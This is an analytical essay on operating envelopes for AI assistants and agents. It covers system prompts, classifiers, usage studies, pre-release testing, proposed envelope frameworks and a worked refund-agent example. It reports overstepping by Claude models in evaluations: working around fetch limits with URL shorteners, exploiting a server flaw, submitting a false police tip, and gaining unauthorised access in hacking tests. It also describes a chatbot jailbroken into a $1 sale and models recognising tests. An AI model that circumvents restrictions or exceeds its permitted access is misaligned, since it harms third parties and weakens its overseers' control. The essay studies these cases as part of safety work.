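A business that builds on a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers don't normally see. An airline might instruct the model to discuss only the airline's flights. Such a limit can be narrow and sensible, but the model has to enforce it on itself. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its ChatGPT-based assistant to agree with whatever customers said, and the assistant then agreed to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. Current models resist such tricks much better, but businesses still rarely test their own combination of prompt, model and customers as thoroughly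 as the developer tested the model.

Refusals have the same weakness when they come only from training. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block some of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests.

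Anthropic still sells its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to all users because it has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", while organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair describes direct access to Mythos as "limited to vetted individuals and organizations". Anthropic specifies the users, topics, monitor and fallback here, and tests heavily in these areas.

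A car company excludes snow because its cars drive badly in it, but Anthropic restricts hacking requests because the model is too good at them. Sending dangerous questions to a weaker model makes sense, but this fallback cannot simply be extended to topics where the model is unreliable, such as difficult questions about drug interactions, because the weaker model would give worse answers.

### Tools, sandboxes and age

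Agents also have limits on the tools they can use. Many coding agents ask the user before running a command or changing a file, unless the user has told them not to. This check depends on the user reading the request. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of such requests. Most were presumably harmless, but a user who approves requests all day may not notice a harmful one.

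Claude Code also checks each website against a blocklist before opening it. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests in September in which this check refused Reddit, the BBC and The Economist before sending any request. The list is an enforced boundary that nobody outside Anthropic can read, and the company does not publish its criteria, so users cannot tell whether a site is blocked because it is dangerous or because of a dispute over copying.

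A stricter method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. In a correctly configured sandbox, the agent's behaviour matters much less, because it cannot reach anything valuable. But an agent that books flights or answers email needs access to outside systems.

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13 and Claude's is 18, but these limits are hard to enforce. For a long time companies relied mainly on people to give their ages honestly. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether an account belonged to someone under 18, partly from how the person used it, and giving likely minors a more restricted version. It also forbids businesses from using its models to expose minors to "age-inappropriate content". Developers test for age as a condition of use through separate child safety evaluations, but these concern abuse and harmful content and may not cover a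 13-year-old asking whether to tell a teacher about a friend's bruises.

### What people use assistants for

Judging whether testing matches use requires knowing how people use these systems. The largest study of ChatGPT use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is by OpenAI researchers and academics including the economist David Deming. They used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no person had to read them. The sample covered consumer accounts and excluded people who had given their age as under 18.

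| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and self-care, creative ideas |
| Writing | 28% | Editing, personal messages, translation, summaries, fiction |
| Seeking information | 21% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Technical help | 8% | Programming, mathematics, data analysis |
| Images and other media | 6% | Making or analysing pictures |
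| Self-expression | 4% | Small talk, relationships, role play |
| Other or unclear | 5% | |

Three topics accounted for more than three-quarters of messages. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up about 6 percent, and relationships and personal reflection about 2 percent. None of the 24 detailed categories was law, so the study did not measure the share of legal questions, which must be spread among requests for facts, advice and help with letters.

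ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even a 6 percent share was roughly a billion messages. If one in a million of those led to serious harm, there would be a thousand cases a week. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Claude's users do more programming, but a similar share of their conversations are emotional. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million Claude conversations were "affective", meaning people sought advice, coaching, counselling or companionship for emotional reasons. Companionship and role play together made up less than half a percent. The two companies defined their categories differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

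The health category can include both a question about protein powder and one about chest pain. Anthropic's January 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude matched a million consumer conversations from November 2025 to more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common tasks accounted for only about 24 percent of use, and the others averaged about 0.025 percent each.

If a developer drew 100,000 test chats from this mix, an average task outside the top ten would get about 25 of them. Even if all 25 went well, the 3/n rule would exclude only failure rates above about 12 percent for that task. A developer can therefore know its users' broad habits well and still have almost no evidence about most of the tasks they bring. Such a list also counts "prepare a contract" as a single task, although contracts differ enormously.

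### What developers test before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, groups its main safety tests by kind of harm. One group covers catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and another covers hacking. A third covers requests that might break the usage policy, user wellbeing, political bias, child safety and mental health. The fourth covers agents, for example whether they refuse malicious tasks and resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file the agent reads.

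These tests found that, in conversations of several turns, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic had switched off the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the result describes the underlying model and probably understates the finished product's protection.

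A tenant's question about withholding rent fits none of these four groups. Developers test professional skills, including legal ones, on benchmarks, but a high score does not show how many tenants would be evicted after following a wrong answer. Much of the safety testing also compares the new model with an older one, which is similar to the FDA's 510(k) route for devices, except that no regulator ever cleared the older model for a stated use.

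Developers draw some tests from real use, though they tend to pick the hard cases. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that it had built its evaluations around conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates did not represent average traffic. Such evaluations are good for finding faults but cannot give a failure rate for any stated set of users. The following month, OpenAI researchers described a test closer to real use, in which they removed identifying details from past conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Because only the last reply changes, the user's recorded messages still make sense. But the method covers only one step at a time, and only the kinds of use that people had already found for older models.

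A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence further. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic scored transcripts of automated tests with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43 percent of them, the scorer judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card does not establish how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

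One cautious response is to discard the affected transcripts. If a developer had 1,000 test runs without a failure and discarded 430, the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3 percent to about 0.5 percent, a tolerable increase. The larger worry is that the remaining 570 may differ from the discarded ones. Dramatic situations, such as an agent discovering that its employer is committing fraud, are probably easier to recognise as tests, and they are also where a developer most needs a reliable result.

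### An envelope that nobody enforced

In its own testing, Anthropic assumed a boundary that it had not built. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had acted on real websites in ways staff had not intended. The models submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

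In one case, on 18 July, staff had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip through its form saying that it might have information. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

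The people running the test presumably expected harmless practice on ordinary pages, but they let pages be picked at random from the web and left the submit button working. This is close to having no operating envelope, because random selection will eventually include pages where even a well-behaved visitor should not experiment.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. A Waymo that drives into a closed lane has misjudged the road or its priorities, and it does not look for another way past the cones. An agent trained to finish tasks may look for another way past a restriction, so a limit that would hold for a car can fail for an agent. With the URL shorteners, for example, the tool's limits presumably applied to the address it received, but a shortened address redirects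 to a different one.

Earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

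In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was AISI's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With internet access and the usual cyber safeguards off, little besides the model's own behaviour could keep it within that scope. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

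The companies and testers have since added technical barriers where they had relied on assumptions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August a classifier was monitoring internal tests for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would not have stopped the false tip, because using the web was part of the task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations entirely. AISI no longer enables live web access by default for cyber tests either.

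This makes testing safer but less like real use, because customers' agents still browse the live web. Anthropic can build copies of websites for its models to practise on, but someone has to choose which sites to copy, and they would probably not have thought to include a tip form for unsolved murders.

### Scoring today's assistants

On the four parts of a working envelope, the leading assistants do roughly as follows.

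| Part | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated boundary | Poor | Developers publish banned uses, but not the users, tasks and lengths of use for which they have evidence |
| Evidence from inside it | Mixed | Extensive for hacking, weapons and some vulnerable users, thin for most everyday tasks |
| Detection of the edge | Mixed | Classifiers look for dangerous requests and likely minors, but seldom for questions the model handles badly |
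| Fallback | Fair for chat, poor for agents | A refusal or a safer model can end a chat, but stopping an agent may leave its work half done |

The missing boundary is the most serious problem, because evidence cannot be matched to an area that nobody has defined. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed framework for stating where an agent performs reliably, so developers who claim that their agents generalise can mean quite different things. One may have tested an agent on household objects in several rooms, and another on travel and shopping websites.

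## What would an envelope for an AI agent contain?

A deployment envelope is an operating envelope for an AI assistant or agent. It lists the users, tasks, inputs, tools, permissions and length of use for which somebody has tested the system. Developers of the leading assistants do not publish one, but researchers have proposed several ways to write one since 2023.

The proposals are easiest to judge on an agent with a single job. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and can refund up to $100 per customer, while staff deal with anything larger.

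### Listing the conditions of use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapted the operational design domain from driverless cars to AI systems in general. It sorted the conditions of use into five categories, which the table below applies to the refund agent.

| Category | What it covers | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Retail refunds |
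| Users | Everyone involved, including reviewers and the people whose data the system uses | Customers, and the staff who take over difficult cases |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | Chat window, order records, payment service |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and so on | Customers who write poor English, for example |
| Assets | Money, data, equipment and staff | The shop's money, customers' addresses |

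Assessors look for hazards in each combination of categories. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier trained on too few pictures of darker skin. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. The assessors rate how severe and how likely each hazard is, reduce the worst risks, and repeat the process until they consider the remaining risks acceptable.

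Khlaaf argues that each intended use needs its own assessment. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" aircraft. By the same reasoning, the shop can assess its refund agent before anyone has shown that the underlying model is safe for every task. If the shop later wants the same model to advise customers on consumer law, it needs a new assessment.

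The taxonomy works better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a boundary, because software can measure few of Khlaaf's categories during a chat the way a robotaxi can measure whether the rain exceeds 10 mm per hour. Khlaaf did not test the taxonomy on a real system and left open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which the risk ratings depend on.

The refund agent's hazards are fairly easy to list because it has only one tool that can lose money. McDermid and colleagues describe a method called a hazard and operability study, in which engineers ask what would happen if a flow in a plant were missing, unintended, too large or of the wrong substance. For refunds, they would ask about a payment that the shop owes but does not make, one that nobody requested, one that is too large and one that goes to the wrong account. Software can catch a wrong amount or account without understanding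 the conversation.

### Permissions and certificates

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal definition of an agent's envelope, with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, and Σ is the set of subjects it may reason about. Φ contains the safety properties that must always hold, and Γ contains the regulations that apply. Λ is the level of autonomy, which runs from suggesting actions for a person to approve (level 0) to acting alone and reporting afterwards (level 3).

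One example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file reports with the authorities or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan or make a trade. It must never tell a customer that the company has reported them. A run of the agent stays inside the envelope only if every step does. Software can easily check each action against the list of permitted ones, but checking that the agent has reasoned only about permitted subjects is much harder.

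Before release, the company would run the agent through simulated scenarios and issue a certificate for that exact combination of code, model and rules. Changing any of these would void the certificate, so an updated model would need a new one. An agent that passed at least 95 percent of the scenarios could go into service, and one that passed between 80 and 95 percent would need a senior person's approval. One failure in 20 might be tolerable for an agent that issues small refunds, especially if the scenarios are harder than everyday requests, but it would be a lot for one that screens for money laundering.

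The evidence for the scheme is modest. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios by four methods and used a language model to judge how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry and its rules covered 48 percent, against 33 percent for a method based on invented types of customer. But a method that gave the model only the agent's role and industry covered 41 percent, and the structured method's lead over it could be due to chance. The structured method was also no better at catching planted faults. A certificate would require 95 percent coverage, about twice the best average.

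Tuan and Sanyal also ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers, without letting it affect real decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A list of permitted actions would not have prevented these misses, since the agent's job was to check names against the sanctions list.

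### Connecting the model to its setting

The shop did not train the model behind its refund agent, so some of the evidence has to come from the developer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining evidence about the model with evidence about the system that uses it in one safety case. One part covers dangers that a general-purpose model could pose in any setting, such as helping with weapons or hiding its behaviour until after release. Another covers the hazards of the particular system in the place where people will use it.

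The safety argument has to show that the system is safe both inside and outside its stated context. Besides declaring that its agent is for refunds, the shop would have to show how the agent responds when a customer mentions that the heater she wants to return is smoking.

Habli and colleagues give an example of how a hazard in the setting can lead engineers to change the model. An experimental system for treating sepsis recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35 percent of cases, while clinicians made such a change in 3 percent of the same cases. These changes can cause dangerous shifts in blood pressure or heart rhythm. The researchers changed the training to penalise them, and the system's rate fell to 8 percent.

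That system had a narrow purpose, and its makers controlled its training. A company that rents a closed model has much less control. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the approach to companies that build such models into safety-critical products, and warns that the models can be too complex for established assurance methods. The shop can still change what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, filters and permissions.

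### Guarantees that lapse

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can keep an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to visit three rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer of software compares its plan with the instructions and the home's policies. A second layer then checks whether the robot's surroundings are within the certified domain. It cancels one visit because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in that room, and it lowers the speed limit for a dim corridor. The third layer controls movement and force, and holds the robot still when a resident steps out.

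Each layer's guarantee depends on the one before it. If the surroundings are outside the certified domain, the guarantee about safe movement no longer applies. The layer that checks the surroundings also sets how independently the robot may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. Most of this carries over to software agents, except the layer that controls movement.

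If the three layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

probability that the system is safe ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

All three layers have to work, because each covers a different kind of failure. If each works 99 percent of the time, all three are guaranteed to work at once only 97 percent of the time. Spare engines, by contrast, make an aircraft safer because any one of them may be enough.

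Bensalem and colleagues give only illustrative numbers. Real ones would be hard to obtain because each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent trials.

### Small domains and simple guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the premise that engineers do not understand learned models well enough to vouch for them in critical work. Bloomfield and Rushby would surround the model with a guard, preferably made of conventional software, that can override it as the simple controller does in an aircraft's runtime assurance. One of their examples is a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, a limit that ordinary navigation and guidance systems can enforce.

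They also suggest changing the job so that a simple guard becomes possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus with its own track would not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

Each guard needs evidence only for a small set of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD. An example in their paper *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph", which radar and automatic braking can handle. Engineers could build several such guards and a selector that switches between them as conditions change. But a simple guard might brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could safely have driven over, so Bloomfield and Rushby would add an intermediate layer that uses AI to make emergency braking rarer.

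They are much less hopeful about guards for a general-purpose model. They conclude that general constraints "cannot provide automated protection nor assurance", because applying them requires information about the situation. If a user asks a model to rewrite an essay, for example, a guard cannot distinguish improving her English from disguising plagiarism. They therefore ask developers of general-purpose models to give other companies ways to add guards suited to particular products.

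### Rules in software instead of prompts

A company can give an agent a rule by writing it in the prompt or by building it into the software that carries out the agent's actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three benchmarks for agents with specific jobs, including τ²-Bench, which tests customer service. One rule in τ²-Bench is that an airline agent cannot help with a ticket if the passenger has already flown any part of the trip. If the rule is only in the prompt, an agent can cancel a flight that has already taken place. The booking software could check the flight's status and refuse the request.

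Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 74 percent of the safety and security rules they analysed, and that 95 percent of those needed only simple, lightweight checks. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a refused action gives the agent clear feedback and lets it try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. The checks have to cover every route to an action, because Claude's unintended actions on real websites often began when it met a restriction and looked for another route.

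Rules can also be too rigid. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care units whose written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, nurses sometimes give the drug on the doctor's verbal instruction. Software that enforced the written procedure would block them. A company that turns its rules into software therefore needs to study how people actually work and give them a way to reach someone who can make an exception.

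Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61 percent had no stated rules, and another 24 percent had only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. The few with rules that a tester could verify were all for agents with a fixed set of tasks.

### The refund agent's envelope

With these pieces, the shop could write an envelope for its agent. The limits in the table are invented.

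| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Stated boundary | Logged-in customers asking in English about an order from the past 90 days, in chats of up to 30 messages. The agent may look up that customer's orders and refund up to $100 per customer in any 30 days. |
| Evidence from inside it | 3,000 realistic test requests without a payment that broke the shop's policy, and ordinary software tests of the payment limits |
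| Detection of the edge | The payment service checks the customer, the order and the amount before each payment. A classifier looks for chats that have moved away from refunds. |
| Fallback | The agent passes the chat and the order record to staff. If the day's refunds reach $5,000, it stops paying until the next day and alerts a manager. |

The daily cap is a consequence bound, like UpDoc's limit on changes to an insulin dose. It fixes the most that the shop can lose:

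largest loss from payments = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent

If the agent goes wrong at the start of a three-day weekend and nobody reads the alerts, the shop loses at most $15,000. With only the $100 limit, the shop could lose $5 million if 50,000 customers had recent orders and the agent paid each of them $100.

The 3,000 tests without a wrong payment show with 95 percent confidence that the agent makes one in fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. At 100 requests a day, the shop would wrongly pay out less than $10 a day on average. That estimate holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, but the cap still applies if customers start making a kind of false claim that nobody tested or the developer replaces the model.

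The cap can fail when several copies of the agent run at once. Suppose 20 copies are chatting when the day's total stands at $4,900. If every copy checks the total before any has paid, each may pay $100, bringing the total to $6,900. To prevent this, the payment service should check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

The shop also can't set the cap much below its usual daily refunds. If honest refunds come to about $3,000 a day, a cap of $5,000 leaves some room, but a retailer a hundred times larger would need a cap of about $500,000. After a faulty batch of products, honest claims might reach the cap by noon, and staff would have to handle the rest.

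### A browser, a terminal and an email account

Suppose the shop's manager also wants a general assistant, and gives an agent a browser, an email account and a terminal for typing commands to a computer. Each tool is useful because it can do many things, so a guard cannot tell from the action what the effect will be. The refund tool takes a customer, an order and an amount, all of which software can check, but a browser tool may take only a position on the screen. A click there could buy printer paper, accept a supplier's contract or delete the shop's best-selling product from its website.

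The payment cap does not cover this agent, which can spend money through any website where the manager is logged in. The most it could lose is roughly what the manager could lose through the same accounts. It could promise a supplier a price by email, or send the customer list to the wrong person. The terminal is even harder to limit, because the agent can write a new program and run it.

The manager can restore some limits by restricting what the agent can use. The agent could have a prepaid card with $200 on it to cap spending, a backed-up copy of the files so that deletions can be reversed, and an email account that saves drafts for a person to send. But the manager then has to read the drafts, and the agent can no longer do jobs that require the real accounts.

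### Limiting situations or limiting actions

A robotaxi's envelope mostly limits the situations it can operate in. To enforce such a limit, the system needs a way to tell whether its current situation is inside the boundary. Snow and fog can be hard to judge, but subjects of conversation are harder. For example, a customer might write that her son's new scooter arrived with a cracked wheel, that he has fallen off it, and that she wants her money back. Her message is both a refund request and a report of a dangerous product, and it may also be the start of a legal claim or a medical question.

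Measuring how far an agent is outside its envelope is also a problem. If a car's limit is 150 metres of visibility and fog cuts visibility to 140, the car is 10 metres outside. Bensalem and colleagues would like an agent's guarantee to weaken gradually as its behaviour moves outside the envelope, instead of ending at the boundary. That requires a measure of how far a behaviour is from the permitted ones, and they note that none yet exists for the rich meanings that language models handle.

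Even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones when most messages are harmless. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 messages fall outside the refund agent's subject, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It catches 180 messages and misses 20, but it also sends staff 196 ordinary refund messages, which are more than half of everything it flags.

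Assistants that rely only on their instructions also stray outside their role. In *OffTopicEval*, a 2025 benchmark, Jingdi Lei and colleagues gave narrow roles to 20 models with publicly available weights and scored them on accepting questions within the role and declining others. The best scored about 80 percent and Llama 3 about 24 percent, although reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably. Newer models follow limits better. On τ²-Bench, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security rule from 52 to 20 percent. Those rules cover the agent's actions as well as what it discusses. Today's strongest models may do better still, but a shop would need to measure how often its own agent breaks the rules.

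Limiting actions avoids most of this difficulty. The $5,000 cap works the same way for the scooter, for a false claim and for a message in a language the shop did not plan for, because the payment service enforces it without interpreting the conversation. The cap requires only that the actions be few and countable and that the agent cannot bypass the check. But it does not make the agent's decisions right, and the agent could refuse every honest customer and pay every dishonest one without reaching the cap.

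### What a consequence bound misses

A cap on an agent's payments does not limit what people do after reading its answers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Moffatt bought the tickets himself, so a cap on the chatbot's payments would not have prevented the loss.

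The refund agent could do the same. It might wrongly tell a customer that the warranty on her $900 laptop has expired, and she might give up her claim. If she asks whether a swollen battery is safe to charge while she waits for her refund, and the agent says it is, the battery could catch fire. Neither answer involves a payment, so the agent's payment record would still look perfect.

Staff who are supposed to catch the agent's errors can also miss them. Refunds above $100 go to a person, who may rely on the agent's summary of the chat. If the summary gives the wrong delivery date, she may approve a $900 refund that the shop does not owe. This is why, in the table, the agent passes on the chat and the order record.

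Persuasion is another gap. Khlaaf's severity scale places manipulation and radicalisation that could cause injury in its second-highest category, alongside errors with serious consequences for many people. McDermid and colleagues note that OpenAI's early list of catastrophic risks included persuasion, meaning convincing people to change their beliefs or act on what a model tells them. An agent can do this through chat alone. A company can reduce exposure by limiting how many people use the agent and for how long, but this does not limit what one conversation can do.

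The expected daily harm from advice has a simple form:

harm from advice = chats per day × share in which someone acts on a wrong answer × average harm

Suppose the refund agent has 100 chats a day, customers act on a wrong answer in 1 percent of them, and each such case costs the customer $300. The harm comes to $300 a day, far more than the $10 a day in wrong payments that the tests allowed for. A payment limit would not reduce this harm, so the shop has to lower the error rate, which means testing the agent on the questions customers actually ask.

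Guards can help with some answers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when an AI system produces a program, a schedule or an engineering design, separate software can often check the result without regard to how the AI produced it. Similarly, the shop's software could insert warranty dates from its own records instead of letting the model write them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a lay person could check an explanation of medical advice, and a customer asking about a swollen battery probably couldn't check the answer either. The shop could write a fixed answer to that question, but only if someone there had anticipated the question.

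## Does generality leave every deployment partly untested?

For a general chat assistant, nearly every subject can produce a surprise like the refund agent's swollen battery, which suggests that nobody can test such an assistant fully. The argument has four premises:

1. Test results support claims only about situations relevantly like the ones tested.
2. An operating envelope keeps a system's use within such situations.
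3. A general-purpose system has no such boundary, or has one too wide for anyone to sample.
4. Nothing else yet does the envelope's job.

If all four are true, every deployment of a general-purpose system includes situations for which nobody has direct evidence of safety, meaning test results from relevantly similar situations. The system might still handle all of those situations well, but nobody would have shown this beforehand.

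### Support for the premises

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three things a test needs before it can support a claim about deployment: a large enough sample, inputs like those of actual use, and a pass that reflects a general property of the system, not just practice at the particular test items. A large sample alone gives a precise result, but only about the test itself. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for reading a narrow result as evidence of broader safety, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

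Much depends on what counts as "relevantly like". A few tests might be enough to show that a car is safe to drive, because the car will behave much the same elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that nobody can assume this of an advanced model or agent, whose behaviour is much more complex. They add that a few serious lapses can change whether a system counts as safe, even if it behaves well nearly everywhere else.

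Premise 2 is true of a good envelope but not of every envelope. Waymo's envelope included freeways, but its cars still handled some freeway construction zones badly.

In support of premise 3, Khlaaf called evaluating general models without an operating envelope "intractable" because they have so many applications. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general tool faces more demands than any single product built on it. It should therefore have stronger assurance, although that is harder to provide. Premise 3 does not apply to a product built for one job, like the shop's, so the argument applies mainly to open-ended assistants and agents.

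Premise 4 depends on the failure of the obvious substitutes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to evaluate safety rigorously by examining them. Behavioural tests have limits too, according to outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case. In that case, DeepMind used test results to argue that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to deceive its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers prepared a counter-case, arguing that behavioural tests of an opaque model cannot, on their own, justify a high-stakes deployment. The reviewers also found it unclear which system DeepMind had evaluated, since a deployed version might have extra tools and a long history of earlier work to draw on.

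Anthropic wrote in September that finding every failure before deployment is still an unsolved problem. Premise 4 is a claim about the present, and better methods could make it false.

### Every system is partly untested

No driverless car, drug or aircraft has been through every situation it will meet, and the missing mass of a test log is almost never zero. On this objection the conclusion is true but unremarkable, and what matters is how much is untested and what is at stake:

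expected harm per use from untested situations = u × f × h

Here u is the share of use that is untested, f is the failure rate in that share, and h is the average harm of a failure. Suppose 30 percent of a writing assistant's requests are unlike anything in its tests, it fails on 1 in 100 of those, and each failure wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. The expected harm is 0.3 cents per request. Suppose also that only 1 percent of an insulin adviser's requests are untested and it fails on 1 in 1,000 of those, but each failure does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is a dollar per request, more than 300 times as much, although the adviser is much better tested.

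This objection is consistent with all four premises, and it is right when the stakes are low. Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically sound testing might be enough for AI products that need only modest confidence, especially if developers also choose the training data carefully and check outputs during use.

However, a company has to know u, f and h to use the formula. Inside an envelope, it can estimate u from its logs, and the envelope limits h. With a general assistant, the users choose the stakes. The same person may ask for help with a birthday message and then ask how much insulin to take after a missed meal. Unless the developer limits how its product is used, it has not limited the harm a failure can do, so generality makes the objection's question hard to answer.

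### A broad model meets less that is new

The model behind the shop's agent was almost certainly trained on text about swollen batteries, even if nobody tested it on one. Defenders of general-purpose AI can therefore dispute premise 4 by arguing that broad training serves part of the envelope's purpose. Narrow systems often fail when they encounter something outside their training, which rarely happens to a model trained on much of what people have written.

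A situation can be new to a model's training, new to its tests, or both:

| | In the tests | Not in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar from training** | A standard exam question | A customer's question about a swollen battery |
| **New to training** | A newly invented puzzle game | A form that a government agency redesigned last week |

Broad training makes many more situations familiar to a model, but it does not test the model in any of them. Anyone who cites broad training as an objection has to argue that untested situations are safer when they are familiar from training, which is plausible.

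Broad models have also become much better at tasks that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do. The score compares how many actions it takes with how many first-time human players take, and 100 percent means matching them on every level of every game.

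The best verified score by a leading model on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent by December with a special test setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). These later scores contradict any claim made in March that such models could not cope with unfamiliar problems.

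Scores on the same benchmark also depend heavily on how the model is run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its earlier reasoning and condensing the model's history as it grew long. Zeng and colleagues went further by having the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. With the same weights, Sol scored 13 percent on the public games in the official test and 95 percent with their software. A developer relying on the official figure would have underestimated Sol's performance on these games about sevenfold. An underestimate can be as bad for safety as an overestimate, because it may hide a dangerous ability.

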